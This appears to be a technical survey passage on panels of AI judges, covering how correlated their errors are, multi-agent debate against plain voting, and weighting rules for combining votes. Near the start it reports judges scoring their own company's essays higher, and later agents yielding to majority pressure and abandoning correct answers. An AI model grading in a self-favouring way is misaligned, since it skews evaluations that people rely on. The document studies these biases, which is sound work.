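Judges can still favour their own writing when they have a reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law essays, uses the median score of three judges from different companies: GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-oss gave its own essays an average of 36.3 out of 100, while Qwen, usually the most generous judge, gave them 30.7 and DeepSeek gave them 21.5. The panel's score was 29.8, of which *GPBam* estimates that 1.6 points came from self-preference. The estimates for DeepSeek's and Qwen's essays are 2.7 and 2.4 points. For other models from the judges' companies,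 the correction was at most 0.6 points. Applying all these corrections did not change the order of the models. However, the estimate compares each judge with the other two, so it cannot detect a preference that all three share.

### Nine judges and about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven companies and three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

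| | MNLI (main set) | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation (ρ) | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On the main set, the panel was about as accurate as its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and more accurate than the typical judge, since the nine judges averaged only 67.5%. On the other two sets, it was clearly worse than the best judge. More judges of this kind would add little, because at a correlation of 0.391 the effective number of votes cannot exceed 2.6, and panels of five already averaged 1.96.

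The last row of the table comes from a simulation in which the judges vote independently. Each simulated judge makes the same kinds of errors as its real counterpart, at a rate that depends on how much the annotators disagreed about the item. Varying the error rate this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main set, so Kohli considers shared difficulty a minor cause of the correlation. That conclusion seems too strong, because an item that people find clear can still be hard for every model, and the simulation treats such items as easy.

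All nine judges were right on 290 items in the main set, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. On 29 of those 51 items, the judges all gave the same wrong verdict, so 9.1% of their 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the judges disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did not reduce their correlation much. The average correlation was 0.44 for the two same-company pairs and 0.39 for the other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

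On the main set, the panel had 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels, or raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike (ρ = 0.456, or 1.94 effective votes) and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies, the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes. The panel scored 92.7%, and its best member, Claude, scored 95.5%.

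Kohli also tried three alternatives to the plain vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The other two use an answer key for part of the data to weight the judges' votes, one by each judge's accuracy and the other by the correlations between judges' errors.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
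| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation-based weights gained the most on three datasets but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli sets them aside as unstable and reports that no other method closed more than 11% of the gap between the plain vote and the result predicted for independent judges.

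### How far Kohli's conclusions hold

The answer key is the most common human label, and many of the items are ambiguous. At least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items in the main set. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these shared errors are therefore answers that many people would defend, so the 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts probably overstates how often the panel was plainly wrong. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. The nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearest items, and even fewer on RewardBench, whose answer key does not come from a crowd's vote.

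Kohli used the answer key to identify the best judge. A lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 SNLI items is too large to be luck, but the best judge was not the same on every dataset. Claude was the best judge on SNLI but scored 68.3% on the main set, so a developer who had chosen it for its SNLI result would have done 3.7 points worse there than the panel. To reconcile the study with that of Verga and colleagues, Kohli says they compared their panel only with the average judge, but their results list every judge separately, and the panel often beat the best one slightly.

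Kohli estimates that people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models, but did not test an actual panel of people. The estimate comes from drawing ten of the hundred labels for each item at random, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. A panel of people with similar training or habits could be more correlated than this random mix. The answer key also favours people because it is the annotators' own most common label for each item, so a large enough sample of them would match it on every item.

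The figure of about 2.2 effective votes applies only to equally weighted votes, so it does not support the claim that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent view. Putting all the weight on one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%.

In the test of accuracy-based weights, the weights could change the panel's verdict on only 11 of the 1,000 items, those where the plain vote was tied. The judges' accuracies on the main set ranged from 64% to 72%, and with weights that similar, a larger group of judges always outweighs a smaller one.

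Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On the same three datasets, 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. Using newer models and more than three times as many judges did not raise the number of effective votes.

The number of people a panel of AI judges is worth depends on the panel's purpose, so the same votes give a different number if the aim is to reproduce the whole spread of human opinion instead of the most common label. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. Estimating these shares from one random person's label gives an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and using m people gives 0.54/m. A panel with a squared error of 0.18 is therefore worth three people. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8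 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human shares were, gave 4.2 to 6.5 from the same votes.

Li and colleagues also found that choosing members carefully can help. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. The best replacement raised the majority's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points on each of four datasets, at both panel sizes. The replaced judges were among the seven most accurate and their replacements ranked between 11th and 32nd, so the gain came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. Li and colleagues selected the best of several thousand panels on the same items they used to score them, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

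### Grading by rubric

Newer evaluations often grade separate criteria, such as grammar or factual accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested four judges on 5,003 such gradings from nine sets of texts with human scores. Two sets required yes-or-no verdicts, and the other seven mostly used ordered levels. Three judges were fast, cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

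The table compares a jury of the three language models with the most accurate of the four judges. The jury returns the median level, or the majority for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Texts graded | Best judge's accuracy | Jury minus best judge (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0% | −2.8 | −5.4 to −0.1 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 79.6% | −2.2 | −4.7 to +0.2 |
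| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 29.9% | −12.8 | −14.8 to −10.7 |
| FED-Turn (chat replies) | 65.3% | −0.2 | −3.0 to +2.5 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole chats) | 60.5% | −3.1 | −7.4 to +1.7 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 54.4% | −8.0 | −12.1 to −4.0 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 71.5% | −2.0 | −5.1 to +1.1 |
| USR-TC (chat about topics) | 70.9% | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| USR-PC (chat in a persona) | 74.6% | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.3 |

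The jury never beat the best judge, and it was significantly worse on three sets. Adding Jev as a fourth member did not produce a significant gain on any set. Neither did having the judges read the whole rubric at once, asking them to reason longer, using more expensive models, or replacing Jev with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge on the same texts they used for the comparison, which gives that judge an advantage. But a developer would not have needed much luck to choose well, because Gemini was the best judge on seven of the nine sets and scored only about two points below the jury on the other two.

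The large loss on learners' essays came from both dilution by weaker judges and an error that all the judges shared. Luna and DeepSeek chose the human level only about 15% of the time, half as often as Gemini, and together they could outvote it. All the judges were also too strict. Human raters put 36% of the gradings in the top two of five levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. Rounding explains part of this gap, since nearly half of the human scores fell halfway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. But rounding raised the human scores by only about a quarter of a level on average, while Jev's scores for vocabulary and phrasing were more than a full level too low. All four judges were wrong on 64% of the essay gradings, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have been right only 36% of the time. By comparison, individual human raters matched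 the other raters' average 51% of the time.

Jev and the language models made many of the same mistakes, even though Jev works differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's twelve most confident wrong answers from each of the seven sets with ordered levels, 84 in total. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with an expected 50% based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human score.

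The human raters had disagreed on most of these 84 items, so some of the repeated answers may have been reasonable. The evidence from HealthBench is cleaner because doctors had been unanimous on eleven of the twelve confident errors there. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected ten.

### Random error, favouritism and shared blind spots

Whether a panel helps depends on the kind of error its judges make. Suppose each judge's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 9 points, one judge adds 6 points to texts by its own company's models, and all judges score a certain kind of essay 5 points too low. The table shows how much of each error remains in the average score.

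| | That judge alone | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error (standard deviation) | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |
| One judge's favouritism | 6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Error shared by all judges | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Weak judges tend to make more random errors, so a panel has more errors to correct. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where models rated debate speeches, pooling three weak judges improved performance by 5 points, while pooling strong judges had no effect. A panel can also help when accurate judges differ in strictness. In *GPBam*, the three judges' average scores for Claude Opus 5 ranged from 70 to 90, and taking the median kept the most generous judge from setting the score.

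*GPBam* also cites a study of German examination scripts that found one of the more favourable results for panels. Pooling three models raised agreement with the experts' marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more. The 0.15 gain occurred when the judges received the full grading instructions, and it is much larger than any gain over the best member in Verga and colleagues' tests.

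*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that choosing a separate jury for each item beat both fixed juries and the best single judge on every task it tested. The best judge varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at checking whether a summary was faithful to its source but among the worst at checking whether it was complete. A panel is more attractive when the best judge varies like this than when the same judge is nearly always best, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's data.

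Other evidence for panels is harder to interpret because it doesn't compare the panel with its best member. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, three legal experts and a group of AI judges marked 50 answers. The group's mark was closer than one expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks on 34 to 37 answers, depending on which expert was compared with the group. This supports using the group in place of one expert, but some of the group's advantage over a single expert may come only from averaging several judges' marks.

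*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel of judges. It argues that the three are not redundant because, without GPT-5.4, the other two would be tied on 22% of verdicts. A third judge breaks those ties, but the tie rate does not show that it breaks them correctly.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges make both random and shared errors. It measures the difference between AI and human scores as an angle, with a smaller angle meaning closer agreement. Averaging five judges instead of using one reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. But on criteria where the judges tended to differ from people in the same way, adding more judges made the average converge on the judges' shared pattern of scoring instead of the human one.

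High agreement among AI judges can be mistaken for reliability. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three human examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. On ten answers, the official grading rules determined the mark, and the models and examiners gave similar scores. On the other five, one examiner interpreted the rules differently from the other two. For these answers, 22 of the 26 models scored at or near the two-examiner majority, and only one came close to the third examiner.

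On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, three leading models scored 0.77 with one another, while the examiners scored 0.36. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 answers. The models mostly took one side of a disagreement between qualified examiners, so their higher agreement does not mean they graded better. A panel of such models would report a clear verdict on answers that the experts disagreed about.

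## Voting after the agents have read each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers and may change their own before the final vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) credits the standard procedure to Du and colleagues:

1. Each agent answers the question independently, giving its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program shows each agent the question again, together with its own last response and those of the other agents.
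3. All agents write new responses at the same time, so nobody sees a revision until the next round.
4. After a set number of rounds, the program takes a vote over the latest answers.

The agents can be copies of one model or different models. With no rounds of revision, the procedure is an ordinary vote.

Suppose five agents work out when a train arrives. Three say 4:10, and two say 5:10, which is right because the train crosses into another time zone. If the three read the argument about the time zone and accept it, the majority vote becomes correct. If the two give in to the majority, the vote is still wrong, but now unanimous. Either way, the agents end up right or wrong together, so their errors become more correlated.

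Models sometimes give in to a majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) gave agents logic puzzles and found that majority pressure made the agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own.

### Social influence in human crowds

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how social influence affected 144 people making simple numerical estimates. The spread of the estimates shrank, but the crowd did not become more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and people grew more confident as their estimates converged.

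For example, suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 90, 110, 120 and 140, for an average of 115. They then learn the average, and each moves halfway towards it, to 102.5, 112.5, 117.5 and 127.5. The average is still 115, but the truth, which was between the two lowest guesses, is now below all of them.

Individuals' average squared error nevertheless fell from 550 to 306. By the crowd-error identity, this average must fall whenever the spread shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same. This complicates some later evidence in favour of social influence. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that the median individual error in one estimation game fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 over three rounds, on a scale of 0 to 100, but this does not show that the groups' averages improved.

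Other studies did find gains for groups. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people who learn from one another can outperform their best individual. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Bahrami and colleagues (2010), who found that joint decisions improve when people can tell each other how certain they are, and Karadzhov and colleagues (2024), who found larger gains in discussions that raised more varied positions.

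The conflicting results may be partly due to differences in the groups' initial answers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) found in a mathematical model that a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that if most people start with the same bias, influence concentrates their estimates around the wrong value.

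### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modelled an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every visible agent that gave it, counting itself:

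new weight of answer k = old weight of k + number of visible agents that answered k.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and can all see one another's answers. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. The table shows how their beliefs change after one round.

| Agents that answered correctly | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
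|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6. The agents may become more or less likely to answer correctly, but the expected change is zero.

The same holds for any starting weights, as long as the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees. If an agent has total weight S and belief p, and it sees m agents whose average belief is also p, its expected new belief is

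(pS + mp) / (S + m) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Identical agents that all read one another's answers always meet the condition. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for agents with different beliefs, in which a measure of the group's belief stays constant on average.

The theorem concerns one agent's accuracy and does not directly give the accuracy of the vote. In the example, the three agents become more alike because they all add the same counts to their weights. Over many such questions, the effect is as follows.

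| | Before debate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one agent | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.635 |

Debate slightly lowers the accuracy of the vote here, because it makes the agents' errors overlap more without making any agent more accurate. But the theorem does not rule out a vote after debate beating a plain vote. If each agent starts with a belief of 0.4 instead, one round raises the majority's accuracy from 0.352 to 0.358, because correlation makes the majority wrong less often when each agent is usually wrong.

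### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five copies of Llama3.1-8B. The seven sets of questions covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets when every agent could see all the others' answers.

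| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The plain vote had the highest average for both models, although it used only five responses per question, while two rounds of debate used fifteen. Letting each agent see only some of the others' responses gave similar results, and having a central agent combine the responses gave worse ones.

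For Qwen, the plain vote's lead came entirely from the two mathematical sets. The vote scored 99% on arithmetic and 94% on GSM8K, compared with 76% and 89% after two rounds of debate. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate matched or beat the vote by an average of 1.3 points, which is only a few questions per set. Voting therefore won less consistently than the averages suggest. For Llama, the plain vote won on five of the seven sets.

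The martingale does not explain the arithmetic result either. After three rounds, Qwen's vote was right on 67% of the arithmetic questions, well below the 81% that one agent scored alone, so debate seems to have made the agents less accurate. When Choi and colleagues had each agent keep its answer if it matched the previous majority, accuracy after five rounds rose from 67% to 89%, so agents had probably been abandoning correct answers that most of them shared.

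This rule and a similar one, in which agents adopt the majority answer 30% of the time, improved Qwen's debates. But their best average was 76.3%, just below the plain vote. A third rule, which locked in any correct answer an agent gave, raised the average as high as 83.6%. It needs the answer key, so it only shows how much debate could gain if agents never gave up a correct answer.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a plain vote and 93.7% to 94.0% with debate. Giving the smaller Qwen agents different roles had mixed effects. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, they scored 84.2% on medicine after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with the vote, a difference of about five questions. With roles such as mathematician and lawyer, they scored 80.3% on GSM8K with debate, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

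### Giving correct answers more influence

Choi's agents count answers without judging them, so a correct answer has no more influence than a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues change this by having agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. If one agent gives the right answer with confidence 9 and two give the same wrong answer with confidence 3 each, the right answer gets 9 points and the wrong one gets 6. Expected belief in the right answer then rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train them to state confidence accurately and use other agents' confidence well.

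Zhu and colleagues' other change is to sample a larger pool of answers and start the debate with the most varied ones, whereas the starting answers in Choi's model are independent samples. This makes it more likely that someone starts with the right answer, but it discards information about which answer was most common. If five of eight samples give the right answer and the other three give different wrong ones, the most varied group of four contains the right answer only once. The proof that variety helps assumes that debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers, and this example shows why that assumption might fail. They report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks.

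*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the counting but adds a "private critique", extra weight that each agent distributes after judging the arguments. Suppose each agent in the earlier example has 2 extra units of weight. If an agent divided them according to its current belief, it would put 1.2 on the right answer, and its expected belief would stay at 0.6. If it instead puts 1.5 there after judging the arguments, the advantage is 0.3. The agent's total weight after the round is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so its expected belief rises by 0.3/10, to 0.63.

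If the advantage is the same in every round, the expected gains shrink from 0.03 to 0.02 and then 0.015 because the total weight keeps growing. The answers also become more correlated as agents read increasingly similar material. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

They train a model on pairs of its own solutions to improve the critique, rewarding it for reaching the correct answer after reading both. They report better debates across several models, but the training also made the models more accurate even without debate, so part of the improvement may come from better starting answers.

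Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use a different model, in which each response is evidence about an underlying concept. They prove that, under certain conditions, debate is more likely to be right than the initial majority vote. According to Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, the model assumes that once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response does not depend on the question or the earlier discussion. It also assumes that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other. The proof requires some further conditions as well.

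A good argument can outweigh several poor ones in this model because agents multiply the evidence instead of counting answers. Suppose a true and a false concept start out equally likely. Two agents give wrong responses that are each twice as likely under the false concept, and one gives a right response that is ten times as likely under the true one. The combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the true concept, even though most of the agents are wrong.

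Multiplying is a mistake if both wrong responses come from the same misconception, because the agents then count the same evidence twice. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model to explain how debate can entrench shared misconceptions. Results for judges have also been less favourable than the theorem suggests. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge vote scored only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and every debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member.

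### Whether a correct answer is present at the start

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measure how much a debate could recover. They call the share of questions on which some agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong "recoverable headroom". It equals coverage minus the accuracy of the initial vote. The gain from debate is then

headroom × share recovered
+ share of questions with no correct starting answer × share solved anyway
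− share of questions with a correct initial vote × share spoiled.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the initial vote is right on 70, at least one agent is right on another 14, and no agent is right on the other 16. If the vote after debate is right on 6 of the 14 and 1 of the 16 but wrong on 4 of the 70, the net gain is 3 questions, whatever caused the agents to change their answers.

Zhao and colleagues made varied agents by adding small random changes to a model's parameters, then chose four that tended to solve different questions. They followed the agents' debates on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers many subjects. The table shows the group they selected without using an answer key.

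| | Initial vote | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds | Initial coverage | Coverage after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 55.3% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 59.3% |

Before debate, the share of questions that at least one Qwen agent answered correctly was 11.7 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the majority vote. After five rounds, this gap had closed, because the vote's accuracy rose by 4 points and the share that any agent answered correctly fell by 7.7. The agents had adopted some correct minority answers and abandoned others.

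In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether agents do more than count answers. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed the stated answers, and showed them to an agent. Correct arguments moved both models further towards the right answer than incorrect ones did, on both datasets tested. This is good evidence that Choi's counting rule is incomplete. However, agents that could recognize a good argument did not always benefit from debate. On MATH-500, debate lowered the accuracy of every group of OLMo agents, even though each group had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom.

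### The same number of model calls

A comparison with a single agent cannot show that debate itself helps. If the three agents in the earlier example all adopted the majority answer, each one's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8%, the same as a plain vote without debate. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), agents were more accurate after debating than single models in 19 of 21 settings, but extra independent votes might have done as well.

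A fair test compares debate with independent voting that uses the same number of model calls. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds make 15 calls, so the comparison should be a vote over 15 independent answers from the same models. Even this comparison favours debate somewhat, because its later calls must also process the other agents' responses. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, gives a better estimate of the computation used.

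Yoa and colleagues compared a vote of seven samples with a two-round debate among three agents. The table shows accuracy, with average tokens per question in brackets.

| | Vote of seven | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) |
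| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.8% (2,400) | 93.2% (5,900) |

Debate used more than twice as many tokens in every row and was more accurate in only one. Yoa and colleagues' own method consults another agent only when the first seems uncertain. With Gemini on MATH-500, it scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens.

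Zhao and colleagues came closer to matching the number of calls, and found that debate scored higher than voting. They compared a vote among 20 independent answers with ordinary debate among four copies of a model, which produces 16 answers over three rounds. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate scored 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, debate scored 60.1% and voting 58.2%.

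Most of debate's lead over voting with Qwen came from 60 questions about moral judgments, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The two methods also used different sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with common settings and five random seeds, but compared debates only with other debates. It therefore remains uncertain, even for these two models, whether debate reliably beats a vote that uses as much compute.

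## Voting rules that take correlation into account

A plain majority vote gives every voter the same influence. If some voters are more accurate than others, or some nearly duplicate one another, a rule that uses this information can choose the right answer more often from the same votes.

### The best weights for independent voters

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) worked out the best rule for yes-or-no questions when voters err independently. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each voter is equally accurate in both cases. A yes vote from a voter with accuracy p then multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1−p), and a no vote divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter's weight is

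log(p/(1−p)),

and the rule returns the answer with the larger total weight.

In the earlier panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, too little to overrule the strong one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a plain majority. With four models at 0.7 beside the strong one, the weaker models can overrule it only if all four agree. The weighted vote is then right 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a plain majority.

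*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to questions with K options, giving a model with accuracy p a weight of log((K−1)p/(1−p)). A model that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69 on four-option questions. On yes-or-no questions its weight would be −0.41, so its vote would count against the answer it chose. The paper proves that no other rule does better if the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Under the same assumption, the weighted vote is more accurate than every individual model, unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If all models are equally accurate, the rule is an ordinary plurality vote.

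The proof treats all wrong options alike, which Ai and colleagues justify by shuffling the option letters. But two models that choose the same wrong answer will still choose the same letter after the shuffle. Shuffling doesn't make their errors independent, so the proof has to assume independence. Ai and colleagues also give versions of their results without this assumption.

### Voters who duplicate each other

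Suppose one voter has accuracy 0.70, and two others have accuracy 0.65 and always agree with each other. The first voter's errors are independent of theirs. A majority vote always follows the pair, so it is right 65% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy gives the same result, because the pair's total weight is 1.24 and the first voter's is 0.85. Counting the pair as one voter reduces its weight to 0.62, so the first voter decides the outcome and accuracy rises to 70%.

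Counting the pair twice also makes the rule overconfident. When all three voters agree, the weights imply an 89% chance that they are right, but the true chance is 81%.

Most voters overlap only partly. The table varies the error correlation ρ between the two weaker voters, keeping both independent of the first.

| ρ between the weaker voters | Their joint weight when they agree | Accuracy if they can overrule the first voter | Accuracy of the best rule |
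|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The best rule changes at a correlation of 0.45, where the pair's joint weight drops below the first voter's weight of 0.85. Several measured correlations between AI models are close to 0.45, so a fairly small difference in ρ can determine whether a pair should be able to overrule a better model.

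### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Weights need accuracies, and measuring accuracy normally takes questions with known answers. If voters err independently, however, one can work out their accuracies from how often they agree. Two voters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

2 × (share on which they agree) − 1 = (2p₁−1)(2p₂−1).

Three voters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the strong model agrees with each weaker one on 66% of questions, and the weaker ones agree with each other on 58%. The left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. For the strong model, (2p−1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so p is 0.9, assuming it is above one half.

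Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method that lets a voter have different error rates depending on the correct answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, list it among the classical methods for combining judges' votes. It needs no answer key. A common way to run it is as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
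2. Estimate how often each judge says yes when the answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Use these rates to weight the votes and recalculate the probability that each item's answer is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Separate error rates for good and bad items matter when a judge tends to favor one verdict. If a judge approves 95% of good items and 60% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by only about 1.6, but its rejection divides them by 8.

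The method fails badly on duplicates. In the example with one voter who is 70% accurate and an identical pair who are 65% accurate, the pair agree on every question, and each agrees with the first voter on 56%. Solving the same equations gives the pair an accuracy of 100% and the first voter 56%. Dawid and Skene's method gives the same result, because treating the pair's answers as correct fits the votes perfectly. Real judges overlap less than this, and in Kohli's tests the method did about as well as a plain vote.

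An error that all voters share is even harder to detect. The votes look the same whether everyone is right or everyone has the same misconception, so analyzing the votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Adding terms for pairs of judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence one another. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if not. For each possible correct answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

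exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j votes yes. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would imply. Comparing the probabilities for the two possible answers gives a score,

b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

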